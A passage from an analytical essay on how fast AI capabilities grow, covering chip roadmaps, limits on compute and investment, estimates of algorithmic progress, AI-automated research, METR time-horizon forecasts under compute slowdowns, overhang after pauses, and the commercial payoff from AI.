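The industry planned the improvement in chips, which is a further reason to doubt that they improve simply because time passes. A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines (which print the circuits), new materials and new design software, often from different companies. None of these is much use until the others are ready, so each supplier needs to know when to finish its part. From the early 1990s until 2016 the industry published shared roadmaps that set targets for coming generations and identified the problems that suppliers had to solve first. Chipmakers expected their rivals to meet the targets and spent heavily to avoid falling behind, and Moore came to call his law a self-fulfilling prophecy.

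Planning can't be the whole explanation, because Nagy and colleagues found the same exponential pattern, at slower rates, in the cost of beer and offshore gas pipelines. But the plan may well have affected how fast chips improved, and choices about where to direct effort still affect it.

Scientific simulations often need 64-bit arithmetic, which is more precise than the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that in Nvidia's fastest data-centre chips, 16-bit performance grew 68.7% a year and 64-bit performance 41.2%. After 2022, 64-bit performance fell because Nvidia gave less of each chip to it. Anyone who had expected steady progress in scientific computing would have been wrong within three years, even though Nvidia kept making the same chips faster for AI.

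The schedule was close to fixed for any one chipmaker, because its rivals would have carried on without it, as Héroult would have without Hall. But the industry as a whole could have chosen a slower schedule.

### Limits on growth before 2030

Growth could also slow without anyone wanting it to, most visibly because of limits on electricity. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and Epoch AI reports that the company expects to reach the low double digits in 2027. One gigawatt is roughly enough for a million American homes. A data centre of that size takes about two years to build, so power limits how quickly computing capacity can grow after a decision to spend more.

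In 2025, shortages of high-bandwidth memory and of advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, held back AI chip production, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. There was no comparable shortage of the processors themselves. Memory also improves more slowly than processors do. Across Nvidia's data-centre chips, the speed of 16-bit calculations doubled every 1.4 years, while the rate at which chips can fetch data from memory took about 3.4 years to double. Processors sit idle while they wait for data, so their specified speeds increasingly overstate what a developer gets. Epoch AI's 49% figure uses those specified speeds.

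Longer training runs will soon stop adding to the growth in training compute. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer that waits can start with better chips and methods and overtake one that is still finishing an old run. Runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and will reach nine months around 2027 if that continues. Once runs stop lengthening, a fivefold yearly increase in training compute would shrink to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips even faster than before.

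The most serious limit is money. Companies were on course to invest nearly $1 trillion a year in AI chips and data centres in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. The leading laboratories' computing power can grow faster than the world's supply while they take a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% at the end of 2025. If they had 20% and their computing power grew a third faster than the total, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, it could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

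For their computing power to keep quadrupling each year from then on, total investment would have to more than double annually, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, even doubling each year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of the world's present output. Epoch AI concludes that this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Yet on its trends page, Epoch AI expects present trends to continue through 2030. The two are compatible if AI begins to transform the economy before then, but in that case the computing trend depends on the outcome that people use it to predict.

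Big technology companies are close to needing outside money to keep expanding their computing power. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. Once they spend more than they take in, they must draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. Borrowing or selling shares would give lenders and shareholders more say in whether the growth continues.

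AI developers may not have good reason to keep increasing training compute at the present rate. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) calculates how much a developer would spend on training if it wanted only to maximise profit, given how fast chips and algorithms improve. Under most of the model's assumptions, training compute is growing faster than such a developer would choose. The present rate makes sense if customers will pay nearly as much for each further improvement in quality as for the last. Developers may be right to bet on this, and they may have reasons to spend that the model leaves out, such as beating a rival. Revenue has so far grown fast enough to justify the cost, but Fogelson and colleagues note that the growth in computing power will last only if this continues.

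### If spending stops growing

Even if investment in AI chips leveled off, because lenders lost patience or governments limited it, computing power would keep growing, since each year's purchases add to the chips already running. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If spending had then stayed at its 2025 level and computing power per dollar had kept rising 49% a year, the stock would still have doubled in 2026, then grown 1.7-fold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028, ignoring chips that wear out. A laboratory could also take chips away from other users, or from its own customers, for one very large training run.

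Those reserves run out within a few years. After that, with a fixed budget and no room for longer runs, training compute can grow only as fast as operations per dollar, which is 1.49-fold a year under Moore's law. If chips resemble the wartime weapons that Lafond and colleagues studied, about half of that progress (on a log scale) would continue regardless of purchases. That would give growth of 1.22-fold a year, plus something for any experience manufacturers still gained. At these rates, a developer would need four to eight years to get the fivefold increase in training compute that now takes one. Most of any further growth in effective compute would have to come from better algorithms.

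## Would better algorithms keep coming without the same people and computers?

Better algorithms come from researchers, who need computers to test their ideas. The second premise of the case for a fixed schedule is that algorithms will keep improving even if particular researchers leave or lose those computers. To judge this premise, we need to know where past improvements came from, which is hard to find out.

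### Measuring what compute doesn't explain

Nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. Researchers work out how much AI should have improved from the growth in training compute alone, and credit the rest to better methods. Economists measure productivity in a similar way, as the growth in output that extra workers and machines don't explain. In the simplest model, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues describe it in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), ability *C* is algorithmic efficiency *A* times training compute *T*:

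C = A · T

If ability rises 30-fold on some index while training compute rises tenfold, *A* must have tripled. "Algorithmic" is a loose label for *A*, which covers everything except compute, including better training data.

Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress in 2024. It covers pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the scores of 179 models on 38 tests onto a single scale and uses it to estimate progress. The highest of the main estimates is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews all of these and adds a best guess.

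| Estimate | Yearly fall in the training compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues | 6×, 10× or 20×, depending on the method | 2× to 400× |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) or about 60× (weighted mean) | 2× to 30,000×, depending on the level of ability |
| MIRI, forecast for the following year | 20× | 2× to 200× |

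The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's estimate measures how quickly later developers can match an ability that somebody has already reached. Those developers already know that it can be done, and they can train on the first model's outputs, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and took 3% of the training compute. But distillation does little to push the best models further, so a catch-up rate of 60-fold a year doesn't mean that the best models would improve that fast.

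Another difference is that the 2024 estimate leaves out post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Much recent improvement has come from that stage.

The data are also sparse. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, did about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of more than 200 million (5¹²), which is absurd. MIRI's result is more robust than this example. A critic objected that it depended on two unusually wasteful models, but when *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* removed both, the median stayed at 16-fold and the mean fell to 44-fold.

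The 2024 estimate has a different weakness. It assumes every developer has equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower. The evidence doesn't support a figure much more precise than "several times a year."

### What the improvements consisted of

If the 2024 estimate is right, algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the innovations responsible. They took a very small modern transformer, with 3.6 million adjustable numbers, and replaced one part at a time with an alternative. Each time, they measured how much more compute the altered model needed to predict text equally well.

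| Part | What it does | Compute saved by the newer or better version |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Shapes the signal that each unit passes on | 1.17× |
| Position encoding | Tells the model where each word stands | 1.44× |
| Normalisation before each step, instead of after | Keeps the numbers inside the model in a steady range | 1.87× |
| Optimiser | Decides how to adjust the model after each batch of text | 1.67× |
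| Learning-rate schedule | Sets how large the adjustments are over the run | Under 1.05× |

Four changes that developers made after 2017 together cut the computing needed only 1.33-fold, whereas multiplying their separate savings would give 3.55-fold. The whole step from an LSTM, the leading design for language before the transformer, to a modern transformer cut it 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of the network for each word, brings the total saving to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

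Most of the missing progress appears to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million adjustable numbers, and measured how the prediction error fell as compute grew. After subtracting the part of the error that no model can remove, they found that it fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for the transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where *C* is now compute. The factor by which a transformer can cut an LSTM's compute and still match it is therefore proportional to

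C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

so it nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. Within the experiments it grew from 7.9 to 29. Extended to the compute of notable models in 2023, about 10²² operations, the move from LSTMs to early transformers saves 352-fold.

The other scale-dependent improvement was a change in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more text. An influential 2020 paper had put too much weight on model size, and correcting this cuts the compute needed at 2023 scale by a factor of 3.7. Everything besides the two scale-dependent changes cuts it by a factor of 2.6. All the improvements together cut it about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of that on a log scale. But at 10¹⁶ operations, the total reduction is perhaps 20-fold, less than chips improve in a decade under Moore's law.

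Measured progress can therefore continue for years without new ideas. Suppose developers keep using the same mixture-of-experts transformer and only increase its compute. Its efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

The figure of 3,360 is uncertain because the experiments stopped at least four orders of magnitude short of the scale it describes. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000, although the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of it. Epoch AI adds that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data probably explains more easily than scale does. But the study may understate how much depends on scale. It counts mixture of experts as a fixed twofold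 saving, while Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers that found savings of 7-fold and 20-fold that grew with compute.

Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of data, but Patel and Han did in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They trained small models on every combination of published designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. With training fixed at 10¹⁹ operations, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. The combined saving was 1.57-fold a year. So algorithms improve even at a fixed scale, about as fast as chips get cheaper. Patel and Han caution that careful selection of text may help large models less, and that the main value of better designs may have been to make very large training runs possible.

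### What a limit on compute would do to research

If training compute stopped growing, the savings from scale-dependent methods would stop growing too. New methods would also be harder to find. As Gundlach and colleagues point out, an innovation that matters greatly at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test, so researchers without large computers could discard it. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* likewise finds that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to discover and confirm. Developers already devote most of their research compute to experiments. By one estimate, only 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to the final training of models it released.

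Growing compute makes individual researchers matter less. Forethought imagines that nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. Even a bad version built then might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, instead of 1,000 times, and the researcher who built it would almost certainly notice. The people who invented the transformer in 2017 needed better judgement, because its advantage was smaller with the compute available then. Forethought concludes that trying to hold back research while compute keeps growing would probably not work.

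Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress depended on scale, but doubt that future progress must. They first give an extreme model of dependence:

C = min(A, T) · T

In this model, a limit on compute eventually stops progress, however good the algorithms are. When algorithms (*A*) and compute (*T*) are both at 10, ability is 100. Raising *A* alone to 1,000 leaves ability at 100, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. If *T* also rises to 20, ability rises to 400.

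They then suggest another explanation for the same history. Developers expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would work well with more and had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a small training run. Under a lasting limit, they would put their effort into the second kind, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Progress at small scale may have been slow because few people were working on it, in which case a limit would leave more room for progress than Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest.

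No experiment has yet separated the two explanations. The second is plausible, since companies direct research to where they expect a return, and the 1.57-fold yearly improvement that Patel and Han measured came mostly from work that wasn't aimed at small models. That rate may therefore understate what a determined effort would achieve. But redirecting a field takes time, and the new methods might help little. If the rate stayed at 1.57-fold and chips improved as they might under a fixed budget, effective compute would roughly double each year. It now grows about 15-fold a year, if training compute grows fivefold and algorithms improve threefold. How much this slowdown would delay transformative AI depends on how abilities respond to effective compute.

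### How methods spread

If the inventors of a method keep it secret and then stop work, the field loses it, but so far methods have spread quickly. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025, which came from several companies, scored within about 0.2 points of one another on their scale. The best models were gaining 0.55 points a year, so the gap amounts to four or five months of progress. Fogelson and colleagues report that open models, which anyone can download, often match the leading commercial models in less than a year.

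Publication is the simplest way for better algorithms to spread. Anyone could read about the transformer in 2017, and the data and designs that Patel and Han tested were all public. Open models let other developers inspect a working design and build on it. Researchers who change employers bring knowledge of what worked and, just as usefully, what failed. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists talent and distillation among the ways Chinese and open-model companies might keep up.

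Secrecy closes the first of these routes and narrows others. Cunningham and colleagues report that little is public about the training compute of models since 2024, or about how the gains from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, grow with scale. Rivals then have to rediscover methods themselves, which takes time and experiments. But a company that sells access to a model can't hide that the model works, and customers can collect its outputs and train their own models on them, which is called distillation. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months, with less training compute. Epoch AI finds this less mysterious if there was a lot of distillation.

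Today's followers, like the teams that matched GPT-3, have the leader's example to work from, and often its outputs. How quickly they catch up therefore makes a leading laboratory look more replaceable than it is. Also, when a method's advantage grows with scale, a developer who knows the method but has a small budget gets only part of the benefit.

### Automated research

The strongest reason to think progress could stop depending on particular people is that AI systems are taking over the research. A laboratory whose models can choose, run and interpret experiments could keep making progress after losing its best scientists.

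AI has already begun to do some of the work of AI research. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, its Claude Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from the year before. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Lines of code are a poor measure of discovery, but Lifland and colleagues also estimated that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November.

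People still do part of the work. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. A laboratory that lost its researchers today would therefore slow down, though probably by less than it would have a year earlier.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI would accelerate its own progress with no additional people or chips. They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year, so tripling efficiency requires tripling effort. Tripling efficiency also adds about seven points to a model's score on Epoch AI's index of model abilities. For the process to sustain itself, those seven points must make AI useful enough to triple research effort again, an increase of about 15% per point. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude had made them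 four times as productive, and the company's models had gained about 16 points since coding agents arrived in early 2025. That is only 9% per point, and the fourfold figure is probably too high.

The threshold depends heavily on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency has risen tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, the threshold by the same calculation is about 7%, and 9% would be enough. If only the 1.57-fold annual gain seen at small scale counts, because the rest came from growing compute, the threshold is about 37%. The 9% is an average over a period in which each point probably became more valuable, and it doesn't include the models released since September.

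Even a laboratory with unlimited AI researchers would need computers for their experiments. Nobody knows how far better thinking can make up for fewer experiments; Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this, but their results were inconclusive. More automated effort also has limits. When METR had AI agents speed up the training of a small language model, the agents found improvements cheaply at first but stalled after a few thousand dollars of spending, while the returns to human work fell much more slowly. Epoch AI has argued that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results could still hold back millions of automated researchers.

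Work on data may be easier to automate, since a model can filter a collection of text, train on it and test whether the result is better. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that shortages of data would slow an acceleration but not stop it. Anson Ho of Epoch AI expects a shortage of compute to be the greater constraint, but gives perhaps a 15% chance that automated research would make algorithms 100,000 times more efficient within a year.

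Automating AI research would make it depend less on particular people and more on chips, because the AI systems doing the research would need chips to run as well as to carry out experiments. A researcher's resignation would matter less than it does now. A limit on computing power would restrict both the experiments and the number of AI researchers, unless those AI researchers first found ways to do much more with the chips they had.

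## How much later would AI arrive if computing power grew more slowly?

To estimate how long slower growth in computing power would delay transformative AI, we need a formula that links effective compute to ability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) proposes one, using a measure of ability called the time horizon.

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates this by timing experts on a large set of software tasks, having the AI attempt the same tasks, and fitting a curve that shows how the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

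The best models' 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Compute also grew exponentially in those years, and Whitfill and colleagues argue that this growth drove the increase in time horizons.

### From compute to time horizons

Let *Y* be the time horizon, *C* training compute and *A* algorithmic efficiency, so that *AC* is effective compute. The model starts by assuming that effective compute determines the time horizon:

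Y = F(AC)

where *F* can be any smooth function. A second equation describes how algorithms improve. *E* is experimental compute, which researchers use to test their ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here *λ* measures how much running more experiments helps, and *β* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate falls when A^β grows faster than E^λ and rises when A^β grows more slowly, so it settles at *λ/β* times the growth rate of *E*. Algorithmic progress is therefore proportional to growth in experimental compute.

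It remains to find *F*. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates, which in this model means that *F* is a power law, so that multiplying effective compute by ten always multiplies the time horizon by the same number. If developers also keep dividing their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, then

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where *c* is a constant. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. These are rates on a log scale, so half of fivefold growth a year is √5, or about 2.2-fold.

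Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. If the power law holds, plotting time horizon against compute on log scales should give straight lines with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and test, over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. Meta had trained Llama models of every size on the same text, which is an inefficient use of compute for some of them, and correcting for this raised the figure to 95%. The slope was 0.454, so ten times as much training compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

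The result comes from only two model families, Qwen and Llama, and the line flattened somewhat at the top. Whitfill and colleagues inferred Qwen's time horizons from its scores on other tests and measured Llama's less carefully than METR normally would. They don't consider the result decisive. It also supports only the first equation, because comparing models that share the same algorithms can't show what makes algorithms improve.

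### The projected delays

For their main projection, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. They compared this with a continuation of the 2018–2025 trend. With the slowdown, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins. The delays are also longer if each increase in compute helps less than the last, as the flattening in the test might suggest. In that version of the model, AI reaches a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability seven years late instead of two.

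The delay depends on the pace of progress. A month of work is about 167 hours, so going from a 4-hour time horizon to a one-month horizon takes log₂(167/4), or about 5.4, doublings. At seven months per doubling, that takes 38 months. But METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January with a larger set of tasks and found that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

| Growth in compute, per year | Time needed if the doubling time is now 7 months | Time needed if it is now 89 days |
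|---|---|---|
| 5× (present rate) | 38 months | 16 months |
| 2.2× (half the growth rate) | 75 months | 31 months |
| 1.49× (fixed budget, chips improving at the present rate) | 152 months | 64 months |

Halving the growth of compute delays a one-month time horizon by about three years at the older pace and 16 months at the newer one. The bottom row probably overstates the delay, because algorithmic progress would not slow immediately and researchers could turn to methods that work well at small scale.

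A slowdown in compute growth causes less delay the later it starts, because fewer doublings in time horizon remain. The best models had time horizons of about 4 hours in late 2025. If only two doublings remained, halving the growth of compute would add 14 months at the older pace and six months at the newer one.

### How later measurements compare

Time horizons have grown faster than the trend that Whitfill and colleagues extended. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalled guessing a month earlier that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. If time horizons kept doubling every 89 days from 12 hours, they would reach one month around the start of 2027, two years ahead of the original trend and before growth in computing power slows in OpenAI's forecast.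 The projected four-year delay to this milestone would then disappear, but the slowdown would still delay harder milestones.

But the estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

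The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time does depend on which tasks METR uses. Since 2024, it has been 89 days with the newer set and 109 days with the older one.

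Some tenfold increases in the time horizon are also easier to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid growth since 2023 may therefore have come from the easier increases. This can't explain all of it, because the longest time horizon rose from about one hour to 12 between February 2025 and February 2026, doubling every three months or so. Fithian's finding also makes it less safe to assume that a power law fitted to short tasks will hold for long ones.

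The faster growth is a problem for the model because, if *c* is constant, time horizons can double twice as fast only if compute does too. There is no sign of such a jump in Epoch AI's estimate that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The choice of tasks may explain part of the speed-up, but better training methods or help from AI may also have raised *c*.

AI's time horizons may be much shorter on real work than on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons at 80% reliability, extrapolated from METR's tasks, with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. The extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If transformative AI requires long time horizons on real work, those doublings are still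 to come, and halving the growth of compute would make them take 15 to 35 months longer.

### If AI can do the research

The proportional result depends on the assumption that compute, and not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues checked what happens when both matter. They replaced *E* in the second equation with

E^(1−α) · L^α

where *L* is research labour and *α* is its weight, which they put at about 0.67 for OpenAI. The company's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. If that continued, halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of time horizons by about 45%, instead of 50%. People alone make little difference because companies cannot hire them nearly as fast as they add chips.

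AI could add research labour much faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence that this has begun. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Outsiders can't check these conclusions properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

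Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), estimated how much more research labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Since training compute also contributes to progress, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Improvements also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra settled on roughly tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally reported a 12-fold gain from the company's internal models.

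Suppose AI made research labour grow tenfold every year while compute grew fivefold. With the weights that Whitfill and colleagues used, halving the growth of compute would then slow the growth of time horizons by only about 30%. Time horizons would still grow slightly faster than if humans did all the research and compute growth didn't slow. Compared with that human-only scenario, a compute slowdown that would have delayed a one-month time horizon by three years would cause no delay. It would still cause a delay compared with a world in which AI did the research and compute growth didn't slow.

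Limiting compute would probably also keep research labour from growing that fast, since AIs doing research need chips too. Cotra's tenfold gain is a level already reached, and sustaining that growth rate would require another tenfold gain the next year.

The formula also assumes that extra labour can always make up for missing experiments. Whitfill and Wu tested this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), but their results depended on the choice of model. In the baseline model, labour substitutes easily for compute. In another, which accounts for the growing size of the experiments needed to improve the best AI models, labour hardly substitutes for compute at all, and the original result that halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons still holds. METR's findings are evidence that labour can at least partly substitute for compute at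 Anthropic, because otherwise faster researchers would have made little difference there. But the findings don't rule out a shortage of compute for experiments later on.

At the other extreme, AI could improve its own algorithms faster and faster on the same chips, a scenario called a "software-only singularity". Whitfill and colleagues assume this does not happen. If it did, a limit on compute imposed after it began might cause almost no delay.

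### Would developers make up the lost time after a pause?

A common objection to pausing AI is that developers would make up much of the lost time afterwards by using overhang, the unused potential (such as idle chips or untried methods) that builds up during a pause.

A pause in training builds up more overhang if chip production continues. Suppose all developers stop training and research for two years while compute keeps growing fivefold a year. When they resume, they have 25 times as much compute, but their algorithms are two years out of date. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, so two years of missed progress is a 12-fold loss in efficiency. At these rates effective compute normally grows 17.5-fold a year, so the developers would be only ten or eleven months behind, plus the time a new training run takes. They could then test ideas with 25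 times as much compute, and in the model the remaining gap would halve every few months. The model therefore implies only a short delay from a pause in training alone, although it implies long delays from slower growth in compute.

If chip production stops as well, developers resume with the compute they had before and stay about two years behind. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. In that model, a laboratory catches up after a pause only if compute has kept growing, which lets it pass each later milestone faster than it would have without the pause.

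Growing compute also makes a pause less stable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a trailing developer that at first needs 12 months to catch up. After a two-year pause that everyone observes while compute grows, the developer needs fewer than six months.

These models assume that money, researchers and chips would all be available when the pause ended. Jeffrey Heninger's *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023) looks for historical evidence of this. He searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause with an outside cause, such as a war or a ban, followed by unusually fast growth as people used better inputs. He found one example, the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War, and no major advance came until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and once drivers put them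 in cars, the record rose rapidly for two years. Even then, it didn't quite return to its old trend.

Other cases looked less like overhang. Americans drank less alcohol after Prohibition than before it, although industry in general had become more productive in the meantime. Heninger had no data on the cost of making alcohol, so this is only indirect evidence. The cost of building US nuclear power plants fell in the 1960s, then rose steeply as safety rules tightened. Campaigners for looser rules hope costs will return to 1960s levels, but they don't expect them to fall as far as they would have by now if the old trend had continued.

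Heninger suggests several reasons why catching up is rare. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. After scientists lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, for example, they worked under strict guidelines. Investors also move their money elsewhere during a ban, and researchers change careers and may be slow to return. He concludes that overhang is possible but should not be the default expectation for AI.

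Heninger's search covered several hundred graphs, but it is limited evidence because few of the technologies had gone through a pause that had an outside cause and later ended. The land speed record is also the case most like a pause in AI training alone, since aircraft makers kept improving jet engines whether or not anyone was racing cars. AI, however, is one of the main markets for the chips it uses, so Heninger expects a pause to reduce demand for them and slow their improvement. But companies would still buy chips to run existing models, so some overhang would probably build up.

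After a pause in chip production, compute could not quickly return to its old trend, because chipmakers would have missed years of manufacturing experience and developers would still have to build data centres for the new chips. If only chip production paused, developers could keep training on the chips they already had, so the delay would build up gradually.

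## How strong are the commercial and military incentives, and what could weaken them?

Developers will keep buying chips and hiring researchers only while they or their lenders expect the result to be worth the cost. The third premise of the case for a fixed schedule is that the payoff is overwhelming. If so, almost nothing should change this expectation.

### The size of the prize

We can estimate the commercial payoff using what employers now pay for work that AI might do. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. One model in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives labour 70% of output, which would put the world's wages at $84 trillion. A more cautious share of 50% gives $60 trillion.

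If AI takes over half of that work in ten years, it will be doing work worth $30 trillion a year at present wages. To an investor who wants a 10% return, a permanent income of that size is worth $300 trillion when it begins and about $116 trillion today. Even a 1% chance of it is worth nearly $1.2 trillion today, more than companies are investing in AI chips and data centres in 2026.

But this assumes that the investors keep all of the gain. If several companies can sell equally good AI, competition will lower the price and most of the gain will go to customers, much as makers of vaccines and nuclear power plants have kept little of the value of what they sell. The table shows how likely success must be for investment of $1 trillion a year to break even.

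| Share of the value that investors keep | Chance needed to justify one year of investment | Chance needed to justify ten years of investment |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.9% | 6% |
| One tenth | 9% | 58% |
| One hundredth | 86% | No chance is high enough |

The calculation is crude because it leaves out income from today's products and the cost of running the AI. It also values work at present wages, which would probably fall if machines did the work for less. Still, the answer depends far more on the share investors keep than on whether wages are $60 trillion or $84 trillion.

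That share is hard to predict. The Decoder reports that Anthropic and OpenAI take 89% of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups, and that investors such as Sequoia see this as proof that most of the value goes to the companies that make the models. But competing models have stayed within a few months of one another, which limits what any developer can charge. OpenAI must also give Microsoft 20% of its revenue until 2030, and Nvidia earns a high margin on the chips.

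A government has less reason than private investors to care whether the developer or its customers keep the money, because it can tax both. It also gets any military benefit. Its incentive is therefore closer to the top row of the table, and it might keep paying after private investors had stopped.

### Revenue and losses in late 2026

Investors expect AI companies to earn far more than they do now. The 34 start-ups had combined annual revenue of close to $80 billion. This was more than double the figure six months earlier, but only about 0.1% of the world's wages.

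Anthropic has grown fastest. Its annualised revenue, which is recent sales projected over a full year, rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in a single quarter, according to Bye, in *An update on AI’s most important number*. On 19 November 2026 it raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public. This beat the record of about $75 billion that SpaceX set in June, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The offer price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, and the shares closed 17% higher on their first day.

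OpenAI is in a weaker position. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put the company's annualised revenue at $50 billion. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reported that it was still about $50 billion at the end of November, 20% below what the company had hoped for. Third-quarter revenue was $10 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*) and the operating loss was $13.5 billion (Landymore, 2026), so OpenAI spent about $2.35 for every dollar it took in.

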